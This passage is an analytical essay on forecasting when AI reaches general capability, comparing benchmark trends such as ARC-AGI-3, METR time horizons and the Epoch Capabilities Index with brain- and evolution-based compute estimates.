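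Peter Norvig, then a research director at Google, agreed with Cardie in 2014 but thought software still had far to go at answering deeper questions. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions in more than 100 subjects, is a good test of his point. According to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026), the best model scored 8.3% when the exam came out and the record stood at 48.4% in February 2026, while human experts score around 90%. AGI Society reports a score of 57.2% for GPT-6 Astra with tools. The remaining gap is between models and specialists on some of the hardest questions that more than a thousand specialists could write, a standard well above what language researchers in the 1990s meant by human level.

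Mitchell estimated that analogical reasoning had covered 5% of the distance in the twenty years before 2012, a pace that implied covering the rest by 2392. The closest current tests are the first two versions of ARC-AGI, in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that connects them and applies it to a new grid. Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, reports that GPT-5.6 scored above 90% on both. On the interactive third version, ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. Puzzles test only part of reasoning, and ARC Prize stresses, in Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, that its closed and predictable environments lack the open-endedness of the real world. Even so, the pace before 2012 was clearly a poor predictor of progress over the next fourteen years.

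Robotic grasping is harder to judge. Dollar's answer implied about two thousand years, although he had seen progress accelerate. In spring 2026 Todd still listed making a sandwich among the things AI does poorly. He mentioned it only in passing, and the task involves much more than grasping, so his remark can't show how far Dollar's subfield has come. It does suggest that physical skills have lagged behind language, as Hanson's experts would have predicted.

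The experts' ranking of the subfields therefore seems to have been more accurate than the extrapolated dates. Constraint satisfaction was already past human level, language came next, and grasping was near the bottom. Hanson's forecast was conditional on current rates continuing, so a change of rate doesn't strictly refute it, but it was wrong by most of a century about when machines would handle language.

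### The same models on two scales

The choice between dollars and multiplications of dollars has a counterpart in current measures of AI. Ho, Denain and colleagues, whose method underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index, compared their capability scores with METR's time horizons. They fitted a line on about 60% of the models the two datasets had in common, kept the rest to check it, and arrived at:

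**time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)**

C is a model's capability score. The formula explains 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. It gives a horizon of 3.8 minutes for GPT-4, which has a score of 1.60, and three hours for GPT-5, which has a score of 2.65. The GPT-5 figure is not far from the 2 hours and 17 minutes that METR measured.

GPT-5's capability score is 66% higher than GPT-4's. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI scores the two models at 150 and 126, a difference of 19%. By the formula, GPT-5's time horizon is 48 times as long. These figures don't contradict each other, because the two percentages depend on each scale's chosen zero point.

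If C rises steadily, the horizon grows exponentially. At the rise of 0.55 units a year that Ho, Denain and colleagues measured at the frontier, the doubling time is:

**ln 2 / (3.69 × 0.55) = 0.34 years, or 4.1 months**

The paper's main text gives a doubling time of around five months, and a footnote gives about four. The footnote is right, because the 95% interval for the yearly rise, 0.45 to 0.67 units, corresponds to doubling times between 5.0 and 3.4 months, which puts five months at the slow end of the range.

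Suppose the goal is a time horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. This is only a milestone, but it can be placed on both scales because the formula converts it to a score of 3.74. GPT-5 came out 29 months after GPT-4.

| Scale | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Goal | Share of the distance covered | Time left at a constant pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability score | 1.60 | 2.65 | 3.74 | 49% | 2.5 years |
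| Time horizon in minutes | 3.8 | 181 | 10,020 | 1.8% | 133 years |

Given the same two models and the same goal, a veteran thinking in capability scores would say AI was halfway there, while one thinking in hours of work would say it had barely started. Dividing by the share covered, as Hanson did, makes the second veteran's forecast more than fifty times as long as the first's.

### When a scale is more than a convention

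The index and the horizon cannot both be the right scale for a constant-pace forecast, but results from later models can be used to test which predicts better. Extending the straight line in minutes from GPT-4 through GPT-5 predicts a horizon of less than four hours by spring 2026. Extending the line in capability scores predicts about nine hours. METR estimated a horizon of around 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from that spring. That estimate was at the limit of what METR's tasks could measure, but even with a large error, the forecast in minutes would be far too low.

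For forecasting, a scale that keeps predicting new results is more than a convention. The case for it is stronger if equal steps on it correspond to something outside the scale, such as equal amounts of time or money, or a fixed multiple of compute. Temperature gained this kind of support when physicists connected it to the energy of molecules, which also gave it a natural zero.

The capability score's zero and unit are arbitrary, but comparisons between gaps in the score depend on neither. For example, it is meaningful to say that o1-mini lies about halfway between GPT-4 and GPT-5, though even that depends on the assumed shape of the curve that connects capability to benchmark results.

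Equal steps have also not always taken equal time. Ho, Denain and colleagues found that frontier scores rose 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 afterwards. Their method for finding such breaks is unreliable by itself, since it detected an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that contained none. But Epoch AI's index shows a similar contrast, with gains of 6 points a year for models without step-by-step reasoning and 14 a year at the frontier since September 2024. Someone who used the index in early 2024 to estimate the time left would have overestimated it by a factor of about two.

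Hours are not necessarily a good scale for the share of the distance covered, even though they have a natural zero and are easy to understand. Nothing suggests that developers need as much effort to take a model from 100 hours to 101 as from one hour to two. The logarithm of hours is a better scale, but perhaps only while developers' inputs also grow multiplicatively.

### Percentage scores for general intelligence

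*A Definition of AGI*, which Dan Hendrycks and more than thirty co-authors published in October 2025, proposes an AGI Score on which 100% means matching a well-educated adult. The score covers ten abilities, worth ten points each, from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. Psychologists developed this theory by studying which test results tend to rise and fall together.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
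|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Many of the tests are easy for people, such as judging whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme, repeating a rhythm, or remembering the plot of a film. The framework describes the tasks but supplies no fixed dataset, so people grade the models by hand and could give the same model different scores. It excludes physical skills and specialised job knowledge, so a system could score 100% without having either.

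The psychological theory existed long before anyone applied it to AI, which protects the choice of abilities from some kinds of bias. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that adapting the tests and weighting the results are later, discretionary choices. If the weighting counted knowledge, literacy and mathematics as one ability instead of three, GPT-5 would score 47%. The list of abilities could also differ, since one version of the theory includes sixteen broad abilities, among them smell and touch, according to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026).

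In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati (2025) objects to adding the scores because strength in one ability can then make up for total failure in another. He calculates that GPT-5 scores 58% with the ordinary average, 16% with the geometric mean, and 0% with the harmonic mean, which penalizes low scores most. His own measure, which averages the results over a range of these methods, gives 24% for GPT-5, up from 7% for GPT-4.

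Fourati's objection is sound, but his numbers depend just as much on convention. The geometric mean of any list containing a zero is zero. Fourati gets 16% because he replaces GPT-5's zero for memory storage with one part in a million. If he had used 1%, the result would be about 40%. He also argues that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, where its strongest version scored about 18%. Less than a year later, GPT-5.6 scored above 90% on the same benchmark, so that agreement was probably a coincidence.

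"A Definition of AGI" (Hendrycks et al.) warns that the total score "could be misleading". A system that scored 90% overall but zero on memory storage would have a kind of amnesia and be severely limited, so the paper recommends reporting all ten scores. Earning 57% of the points also may not take 57% of the effort. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on memory storage, so their scores give no rate of progress to extrapolate. A single invention might bring most of those ten points at once, or they might take longer than all the others together.

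ARC-AGI-3 scores show that the percentage completed can be a poor guide to the time remaining. In April 2026, Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported that the best models scored below 1%. Alberto gives 0.43% for GPT-5.5, released that month, and 7.8% for GPT-5.6, released in July. At that pace, the remaining 92 points would have taken another two and a half years. Less than two months after GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard setup. Progress can also start quickly and then slow down if the easiest points come first.

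Extending the AGI Score in a straight line from GPT-4 through GPT-5 gives 95% in August 2028 and 100% in early 2029. Adam Khoja, a co-author of the paper, makes a similar forecast on broader grounds. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) describe AI as halfway to AGI and expect ordinary research and engineering to cover most of the rest. Khoja puts the chance of a score of at least 95% at 50% by the end of 2028 and 80% by the end of 2030. He later wrote that newer models had made him more confident.

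Nobody appears to have published a full set of scores for those newer models. The *A Definition of AGI* website still showed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* still used the original results in November. Todd expected GPT-5.4 to score above 57%, especially on memory when other software supports the model, but doubted that it would reach 100%. He also doubted that 100% would be enough for general intelligence, since some of the missing abilities may be hard to test. The field has not settled on this scale either. Five months after the Hendrycks paper, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) wrote in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* that there was still no clear framework for measuring such progress, and proposed their own.

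Percentages without a stated scale are even harder to use. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI says 70% to 80% we're to AGI*, quotes Greg Brockman's estimate from the spring that he was "basically 70 to 80% there". If progress had started from zero when Brockman and others founded OpenAI in 2015, a constant pace would have left between two and a half and four and a half years to go. Five months later, he said he thought AI had reached AGI. Without a stated test, nobody can tell whether the last quarter of the distance went by about eight times as fast as the rest or his idea of AGI had changed.

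## The argument that unknown difficulty defeats extrapolation

Brockman's estimate of how close OpenAI was to AGI and the much lower estimates that Hanson collected from AI veterans both depended on where the forecaster thought the goal was. Some critics doubt that anyone can locate the goal by looking at what AI does today. If they are right, forecasters could measure the rate of progress perfectly and still not know when AI will reach general capability.

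Their argument has three premises:

1. A trend predicts the level that AI will reach on some scale by a given date.
2. To get a date for general capability, a forecaster also needs the level of general capability on the same scale.
3. General capability includes tasks that no AI system can do yet, and present results cannot reliably show where those tasks lie on the scale.

The critics conclude that the trend alone gives no date.

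The first premise is true as long as the growth rate lasts, and the second follows from the arrival formula. Most of the disagreement is about unsolved tasks. The conclusion does not imply that general AI is far away, and a sceptic who accepts it cannot use the same trend to argue for arrival in 2060. It also allows other evidence about the distance, such as the comparison with the human brain that Erdil prefers to extrapolation.

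### First steps and receding milestones

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who criticised AI research from the 1960s onwards, called the mistake the first-step fallacy, a name he took from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. In *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012), he argued that early success does not show that more of the same work will finish the job, because there may be a serious obstacle that nobody has noticed. His brother Stuart compared AI researchers' claims of progress to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Climbing does take the monkey higher, but no improvement in climbing will get it to the moon.

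The software engineer Steve Newman makes a milder claim in *The AI Progress Paradox* (Second Thoughts, 2023). He thinks researchers may be taking the right approach but cannot tell how much work remains, because the full size of some problems becomes clear only as people solve parts of them. In cancer research, doctors first needed drugs that could attack cancer cells. Then they found that a drug that worked for one patient failed for another, because cancer is many diseases. Later they had to get drugs inside solid tumours and stop tumours from mutating. Today's treatments would have seemed miraculous to a researcher in the 1970s, yet cancer is still the second most common cause of death in the United States.

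In Second Thoughts' *Toward Better AI Milestones*, Newman also explains why AI tends to pass tests of an ability before it has the ability itself. People cannot easily score "reasoning" or "practising law", so they score chess or the bar exam instead. Chess is easy to score because the board is a small, closed world, but this also makes it possible to win by searching through moves. Naam sees a similar bias in current benchmarks, whose designers need tasks that a machine can mark and so choose tidier work than people do in their jobs.

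The idea of receding milestones is hard to test, because a believer can take every success as evidence that the goal was always harder than people thought. Newman reduced this problem by listing milestones in advance, including proving new theorems of real significance, completing software projects of various lengths without help, and doing the laundry in a stranger's house. AI has clearly passed the first, given the results that Kalai describes, and agents now finish some software tasks that take people more than eight hours. The laundry looks further off, if Todd was right in spring 2026 that AI was still bad at making a sandwich. When Newman wrote the list, he was thinking about general AI on a timescale of decades, and AI has progressed much faster than that in mathematics.

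### Eighteen years from a race to the freeway

In 2007, driverless cars completed the Urban Challenge, a race held on a mock city course by DARPA, the US defence research agency. The result helped start a multibillion-dollar industry. Newman points out that sixteen years later, companies' cars had driven millions of miles with nobody at the wheel but were still not ready for general use.

The industry progressed quickly, but engineers had badly underestimated how many unusual situations a driver has to handle. One car, for example, drove into a construction site and stopped in wet concrete. Engineers also had to solve some problems before they could discover others. A car that cannot stay in its lane never gets far enough to be confused by windblown rubbish, and a car confused by rubbish never covers enough miles to meet many fire crews. Newman knew of nobody who had predicted that people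 would disable the cars by putting traffic cones on their bonnets.

Driving also requires extreme reliability. Americans drive roughly 80 million miles for every road death, so a self-driving car that copes with 99.9% of journeys may still be a long way from replacing human drivers. Engineers could measure how well the cars handled ordinary roads, but they could learn little from this about the rare situations that limited the cars.

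Newman returned to the subject in *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* (Second Thoughts, August 2025). He wrote that a teenager learns to drive in under 100 hours, whereas Waymo's cars had logged millions of hours and were still working up to highways and snow. Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in three regions that November. Self-driving cars were therefore possible, but in 2007 they were much further away than the race suggested.

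### ARC-AGI-3 in eight months

ARC-AGI-3 shows the opposite error. Its designers built it to expose what AI could not do, and models then improved on it extremely quickly.

The games in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) come without instructions and take place on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. A player can use at most five keys, undo a move and select a cell. The first level of each game is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The games use no words, numbers or familiar objects, so knowledge from the internet helps very little. People solved every game, most of them within minutes.

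| 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Setup that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.37% | – |
| April | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | – |

The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports the March score, the best of any frontier model at launch. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the September scores. The standard-setup scores for November are in thezvi's reviews of the two models, and Faisal (2026) also reports the 100% in *ARC Prize 2026*.

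Part of the jump comes from the scoring. Each level's score is the human's number of actions divided by the AI's, squared and capped at 100%. An AI that needs five times as many actions as the person scores 4%. If it becomes four times as efficient, it scores 64%. ARC Prize also planned to stop agents at five times the human count, so a model that was only slightly too slow would get the same zero on that level as a model that understood nothing. A score near zero was therefore very weak evidence of how close a model was to success.

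The standard test setup also hid some of GPT-5.6's ability, because the model lost its reasoning after each action. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the score rose from 7.8% to 38.3% when OpenAI ran the same model with settings that kept its reasoning between steps and summarised older material. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, accepted such settings as fair if they were not developed for the benchmark and were available to every customer.

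Companies may also have trained their models on similar games. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that on Witness, a private test made of similar puzzle games, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, than on ARC-AGI-3. It did worse than Opus 4.8 when a game combined rules in an unfamiliar way. ARC Prize had already seen signs of such training on earlier versions of ARC-AGI. While solving a puzzle from one of them, Google's Gemini 3 used the correct code number for each colour, although nobody had given it the code.

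Even so, the improvement is real. Live Science reports that GPT-6 Astra used 51.7% fewer actions per level than people on average. A scoring rule could not produce that difference. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) calls the model impressive and says he feels vindicated that it builds symbolic models of its surroundings, as he had long argued AI should. He does not know how robust that ability is, and he expects the model to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world.

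The first ARC-AGI test supports both Dreyfus and his opponents. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), scores stayed below 20% for five years, until 2024. Larger models trained in the usual way made little difference, and the *ARC-AGI-3* paper reports that models without step-by-step reasoning still did poorly on the first test in March 2026. Anyone who extended the trend in ordinary training would have been right that this method was not on course to solve the test, but wrong to conclude that AI would not solve it, because reasoning models later did.

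Forecasts based on the early results varied widely. A straight line through the scores of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 put mastery years away, whereas Alberto extended the curve on the chart and got mastery by the end of the year. Chollet has said that at launch he guessed about a year, depending on how directly companies targeted the test. GPT-6 Astra mastered the test in less than six months with the setup that preserves its reasoning, but no model had reached 100% on the standard setup by November. Chollet's guess may therefore still turn out to be about right, and an expert's judgement can evidently be useful even where a trend is not.

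### Why near-zero scores are hard to place

A statistical model cannot solve this problem by putting every benchmark on one scale. The method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index predicts a score of σ(α(C − D)), where C is the AI's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. A score of 0.37% implies that α(C − D) is about −5.6, which many combinations of slope and difficulty can produce.

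The table shows four of them and how long the frontier would take to reach a score of 50% if capability rose 0.69 units a year. That is the more recent of the rates Ho, Denain and colleagues measured.

| Assumed slope | Distance to a 50% score | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.6 units | 8 years |
| 4 | 1.4 units | 2 years |
| 10 | 0.56 units | 10 months |
| 20 | 0.28 units | 5 months |

All four rows fit the March score perfectly. A model actually passed 50% in less than six months, which is closest to the last row, although the squared scoring and training on similar games probably made the curve look steeper.

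Scores from several models can narrow the range, but only if they are far enough apart to estimate the slope from. When every score is below half a percent, one level solved by luck can completely change the estimate. If every model scores exactly zero, raising the assumed difficulty always improves the fit, so the estimate depends on whatever limit the researcher imposes. By July, scores of 7.8% and 30.2% made the slope much easier to estimate, but models had already covered most of the distance to 50% on this scale.

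This weakness tends to make unsolved benchmarks look too hard, as Ho, Denain and colleagues suspected of theirs, so it gives sceptics no reason to think that general AI is distant. With self-driving cars, forecasters underestimated the difficulty, and nobody had put the hardest situations on the scale. The third premise holds in both cases, at least if "reliably" means well enough to choose between one year and eight.

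### How growth shrinks the error

The best reply is that forecasters do not need to know the distance precisely, because a goal 100 times further up the scale than expected takes only 6.6 extra doublings under the arrival formula.

The table uses METR's original and latest doubling times for the time horizon, and the much slower rate OpenAI's figures imply for work its agents can complete with 80% reliability.

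| Goal is further than assumed by | Extra doublings | Delay at 3.6 months each | Delay at 7 months each | Delay at 19 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.3 | 1.0 years | 1.9 years | 5.3 years |
| 100 times | 6.6 | 2.0 years | 3.9 years | 10.5 years |
| 1,000,000 times | 19.9 | 6.0 years | 11.6 years | 31.6 years |

At the fastest rate, one doubling every 3.6 months, an estimate of the difficulty that could be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction still gives a window only four years wide. That is precise enough for many decisions. A government planning for the 2030s doesn't need to know whether the goal is a month-long task or a year-long one. Not knowing the difficulty also doesn't by itself justify a forecast of many decades. At this rate, a thirty-year delay requires underestimating the difficulty by 100 doublings, or a factor of about 10³⁰.

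The reply is much weaker when the trend is slow. If the reliability of self-driving cars had doubled once a year, and the necessary level had been a million times higher than engineers thought, the cars would have reached it twenty years later than the engineers expected.

The reply also assumes that the goal is somewhere on the scale, that later steps take no longer than earlier ones, and that a single number can represent everything the goal requires.

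### Abilities that the scale leaves out

Newman uses a chart of old benchmarks to show that extending one trend can fail to predict another. In 2013 a forecaster could have extended the line for speech recognition by two years, but could not have used it to predict that reading comprehension scores would rise rapidly after 2016 (Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*). Forecasters also cannot predict scores on benchmarks that will challenge the models of 2035, because nobody has written those benchmarks yet.

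METR's time horizon solves part of this problem, since people can estimate how long almost any task takes. Newman objects that its tasks still came from the kinds of work that language models do best. On METR's 16-point scale of messiness, the longer tasks averaged 3.2 and none scored above 8, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. The trend therefore covers only tasks that are much less messy than research. Exponential growth doesn't solve this, because the distance to an ability that the time horizon doesn't measure can't be expressed as a number of doublings.

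How much this matters depends on whether abilities rise together. If a single underlying capability drives them all, a forecaster can leave most of them out and still get a roughly correct date. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) compared a single index with several separate factors on economic benchmarks, and found that tests of the data's structure and tests of prediction gave conflicting results.

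Newman's own example is a reason not to be too pessimistic. In 2025 he wrote that current models were almost completely incapable of solving ARC-AGI-2 puzzles that take people a few minutes. Faisal reports that this year's winning entry in the ARC Prize competition scored 91.25% on that test, up from 24.03% for last year's winner. Models may gain an ability that the trend does not capture before the trend reaches the target level.

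Newman admits that he does not know what current systems lack. He has suggested memory, continuous learning, judgement and insight, but calls all of these debatable. If nobody can describe the gap, closing it might take one invention or twenty.

### When the steps get harder

Even a scale that includes the goal can mislead if equal steps along it become harder. Newman doubts that someone who can manage a one-month project is nearly ready for a two-month one. The longer project might begin with two weeks of testing different approaches, or with a course in a new programming technique, and neither would make sense with only a month available.

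Training may also get harder as tasks get longer. When developers let a model attempt a task and reward success, they learn roughly one bit from each attempt, which is whether it worked. A model practising one-minute tasks produces that bit quickly, but a model that took a month over each task would produce only twelve bits a year. The delay would be less extreme in practice, because models work faster than people and companies can run thousands of attempts at once, but each long attempt would still use much more compute than a short one. Splitting a project into short pieces doesn't fully solve the problem, because a programmer understands the whole project better after finishing each part, and an agent that forgets everything between parts would lose that understanding.

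Some measures exaggerate AI progress, but others hide it. Newman proposed scoring AI by the share of open requests on public software projects that it could complete. He then noticed that as AI improves, people will use it to clear the requests it can handle, leaving only the ones it can't. The score would therefore stay near zero however good the AI became.

### The slowest component

General capability requires many abilities at once. A system that cannot learn from its past mistakes doesn't meet the threshold, however well it writes software. The date of general capability therefore depends on when the last necessary ability is developed.

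Suppose a job requires three abilities, each at a time horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. The figures are invented.

| Ability | Horizon now | Doubling time | Doublings needed | Time to goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 16 hours | 3.6 months | 3.4 | 1.0 years |
| Dealing with vague instructions | 1 hour | 5 months | 7.4 | 3.1 years |
| Learning on the job | 1 minute | 7 months | 13.3 | 7.8 years |

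An index that averages the three on a logarithmic scale needs 8.0 doublings and gains one every 4.8 months, so it reaches 167 hours in 3.2 years. By then the system can write software that would take a person about 14 years, but its horizon for learning on the job is 47 minutes. The average therefore gives a date four and a half years too early, and no one can see the error unless someone has measured learning on the job. If that ability is at zero, the table can't be used to calculate a date.

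Uncertainty makes this worse. If each of the three abilities has an independent 50% chance of arriving by 2030, the chance that all three arrive by then is only 12.5%. A forecaster who is right about each ability separately can still be much too optimistic about when all three will have arrived.

In practice the chances are not independent. The same chips, data and training methods improve many abilities at once, which raises the combined probability towards 50%. If AI becomes very good at programming and research, it may also speed up work on learning or vision, which would shorten the slowest ability's doubling time. The example shows that averages can mislead, but it doesn't show that the weakest ability will stay weak.

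The slowest-component problem is much less serious for automated coding than for general capability, because automated coding can arrive while other abilities lag. Newman notes that particular applications, such as chess, often turn out not to need general intelligence.

### Easy questions, every time

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) looked directly for models' weak abilities by writing 544 questions that most people can answer without special knowledge. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. They grouped the questions into families of four close variants and tested 18 models.

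The five best models answered 96 to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When they had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and the variants in a family, their average fell to 85.8%, with scores from 80.5% to 92.4%. All five could solve every family at least some of the time, so they mostly had the ability but used it inconsistently.

Small error rates matter when a job has many steps. If a system gets each step right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will complete four steps without error 89% of the time, twenty steps 54% of the time and a hundred steps 5% of the time. A person or an AI that notices and corrects mistakes can do much better. But a high average score on single questions is weak evidence that a system can work for a month without supervision.

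The failures were also concentrated in visual perception, which accounted for 73% of wrong answers. Letting the model reason for longer helped far less with pictures than with text. This pattern is what we would expect if visual perception were improving more slowly than other abilities. The same companies' models have made major advances in mathematics, so a scale based mainly on mathematics and code would rate them far above the level needed to count mugs.

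The exam exaggerates the weakness somewhat, because Kelly and colleagues built each family from a question that at least one of five models had got wrong. The questions are therefore not a fair sample of what people find easy. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* also reports that models made significant progress on the exam over the previous six months, and the company is already asking the public for new questions that models get wrong. If people keep finding such questions at the same rate, that will be better evidence of the remaining distance than the score on the current set.

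### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project had to estimate all these unknowns. Its original timeline model extrapolated the trend in METR's time horizon to a level at which AI could replace human programmers. The forecasters chose that level by judgement, so Kokotajlo could later cut it from three years of work to one. They also gave substantial weight to a version in which each doubling of the time horizon took 10% less time than the one before.

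This second choice can make the first almost irrelevant. The table starts from a horizon of 16 hours, assumes the first doubling takes four months, and counts 2,000 hours as a year's work.

| Required horizon | Each doubling 10% longer | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 38 months | 28 months | 21 months |
| 3 years | 50 months | 34 months | 24 months |
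| 100 years | 106 months | 54 months | 30 months |
| No limit | Never | Never | 40 months |

If doublings get shorter, moving the goal from one year of work to a hundred years delays its arrival by nine months. If they get longer, the delay is more than five and a half years. The curve in the last column also reaches an infinite horizon after 40 months, whatever the starting horizon. On that curve, if today's horizon were a twentieth of a second instead of 16 hours, the one-year goal would arrive only 17 months later.

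The pseudonymous physicist titotal made this a central complaint in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025). titotal argued that the forecasters gave little justification for a curve that reaches infinity within a few years almost regardless of the data, and that the curve did not fit METR's past measurements well. Lifland accepted some of the criticisms, and the forecasters later replaced the model. The replacement still has a parameter for whether doublings get easier, which METR found could move the date of automated coding by two decades.

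There is a good argument for assuming that doubling times will shorten. An AI that matched people on tasks of every length would have no finite horizon, and AI could never reach that level with a constant doubling time. If AI does reach it, doublings must speed up. METR's estimates of the doubling time have also fallen, from seven months to 3.6. But the argument does not establish when the speed-up begins or how strong it is. Newman sees no obvious reason why going from one month to two should be easier than going from one minute to two, though he doesn't expect it to be harder either. A constant rate is a reasonable starting point between the two views, and the table shows how much a forecast can shift in either direction if the rate isn't constant.

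The group's forecast slipped to the early 2030s and then, within a year, returned to roughly where it began. In the original scenario, which Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* summarised in April 2025, AI passes human level in mid-2027 and reaches superintelligence by early 2028. 一色, who had found that scenario close to fortune-telling, reported in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* that the December 2025 version put automated coding in May 2031 and superintelligence in July 2034. Malcolm Murray, one of the writers of the International AI Safety Report, said that many people had pushed their dates back that year because they had realised how uneven AI's performance was (tportal's *AI apokalipsa se odgađa?*). By November 2026, the group gave a 35 to 65% chance of reaching the expert threshold before 2028, which put the middle of its range near the end of 2027.

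The sceptics would expect changes of this size in a forecast whose goal is a matter of judgement, but the changes don't make the forecast worthless. The group publishes its assumptions, so titotal could find a specific fault and Kokotajlo could explain a specific change. Judgement also has a decent record in this case. In 2021 Kokotajlo described the next five years of AI, and Astral Codex Ten, whose author volunteers for the project, found the description basically reasonable up to 2025. The description misdated the US restrictions on chip exports to China and predicted a rise in AI propaganda that had not appeared, but Kokotajlo wrote it more than a year before ChatGPT.

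Even with hindsight, people disagree about whether the *AI 2027* scenario was too fast. thezvi reads METR's investigation of Anthropic as showing that AI research is several months ahead of the scenario, while Naam compares the scenario with tasks inside OpenAI and concludes that AI is more than a hundredfold behind.

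## Estimating the distance from brains, evolution and scaling laws

Scores near zero reveal little about how hard an unsolved task is. The human brain may be more informative, because it proves that a physical system can do all the cognitive work people do, and researchers can estimate how much computation it performs. They can use that estimate to place general AI capability on the scale of training compute, regardless of what today's models can do.

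### Erdil's bounds

Erdil recommends this approach for tasks that AI does badly or not at all. He thinks economists in particular have relied too much on what AI could do at the time they wrote. In 2013 Frey and Osborne estimated which jobs computers might take over, and assumed that computers could do a task only if a programmer could write out its rules. Neural networks soon learned tasks for which nobody could write rules. In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add only about 0.7% to economic output over ten years. He assumed that language models could help with about 20% of tasks, that automation would be profitable for 23% of those, and that it would cut their cost by about 15%. Erdil finds this reasonable for somewhat better versions of existing models, but he expects most of the gains to come from tasks that models cannot do yet.

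For any cognitive task a brain can perform, he argues that these resources should be enough:

1. 10¹⁵ FLOP per second to run the system, roughly what the brain is thought to perform.
2. 10²⁴ FLOP to train it, because a person lives about 10⁹ seconds by the age of 30, and 10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴.
3. A learning algorithm much smaller than 100 megabytes, which an evolutionary search could find with far less than 10⁴⁵ FLOP.
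4. As much training data as a person takes in over those years.

The size limit comes from the human genome, which has to contain the instructions for building a brain that learns. The search limit comes from physics, which restricts how much useful computation could have taken place during evolution. (The 10⁷⁶ FLOP that Xu derived from Hanson's survey is far beyond it.)

Erdil thinks companies already have the computing power and data for most tasks but lack the algorithm. This suggests that AI will first master the tasks evolution had the least time to refine in people. Evolution had hundreds of millions of years to refine vision and movement but very little time to refine scientific reasoning, so people's advantage should be smallest in science. Results since he wrote fit this well. AI has proved famous conjectures, while most of models' wrong answers to the easy questions in Google's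 Humanity's First Exam involved looking at pictures.

### A one-in-five chance by 2030

Nobody knows how much computation it will take to find an algorithm as good as the brain's. Erdil therefore assumes that each tenfold increase in the field's cumulative compute is equally likely to be the one that succeeds. The range starts at what the field had already spent by March 2025, which he puts between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ FLOP, and ends at 10⁴⁵. The chance of success is then:

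**chance = factors of ten added / factors of ten in the range**

He expects cumulative compute to grow about a thousandfold, or three factors of ten, by the end of the decade. This gives a 3/15 (20%) chance of human-level AI by 2030 if the starting point is 10³⁰, and 3/19 (16%) if it is 10²⁶. He halves the 20% to 10% in case the model is wrong, but says the true figure should be significantly higher because a company can make up for a worse algorithm by spending more on training and running the system.

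If compute kept growing at that pace, the chance would reach 50% between about 2040 and 2044. Erdil's overall view is close to this. The Dwarkesh Podcast's *AGI is still 30 years away* (2025) gives his timeline as 2045 or later.

The upper limit is easy to dispute. Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, explain that Erdil's figure converts the solar energy reaching the Earth into computation at the Landauer limit, the least energy that physics allows for erasing a bit. Living things are much less efficient. The table shows the chance by 2030 recalculated with other limits that Ahuja and Schmidt derived or collected.

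| Upper limit (FLOP) | Basis | Chance from 10²⁶ | Chance from 10³⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10⁴⁰ | Solar energy used as efficiently as the human body uses it | 21% | 29% |
| 10⁴¹ | All animal brains since the first neurons | 20% | 27% |
| 10⁴⁵ | Erdil's limit | 16% | 20% |
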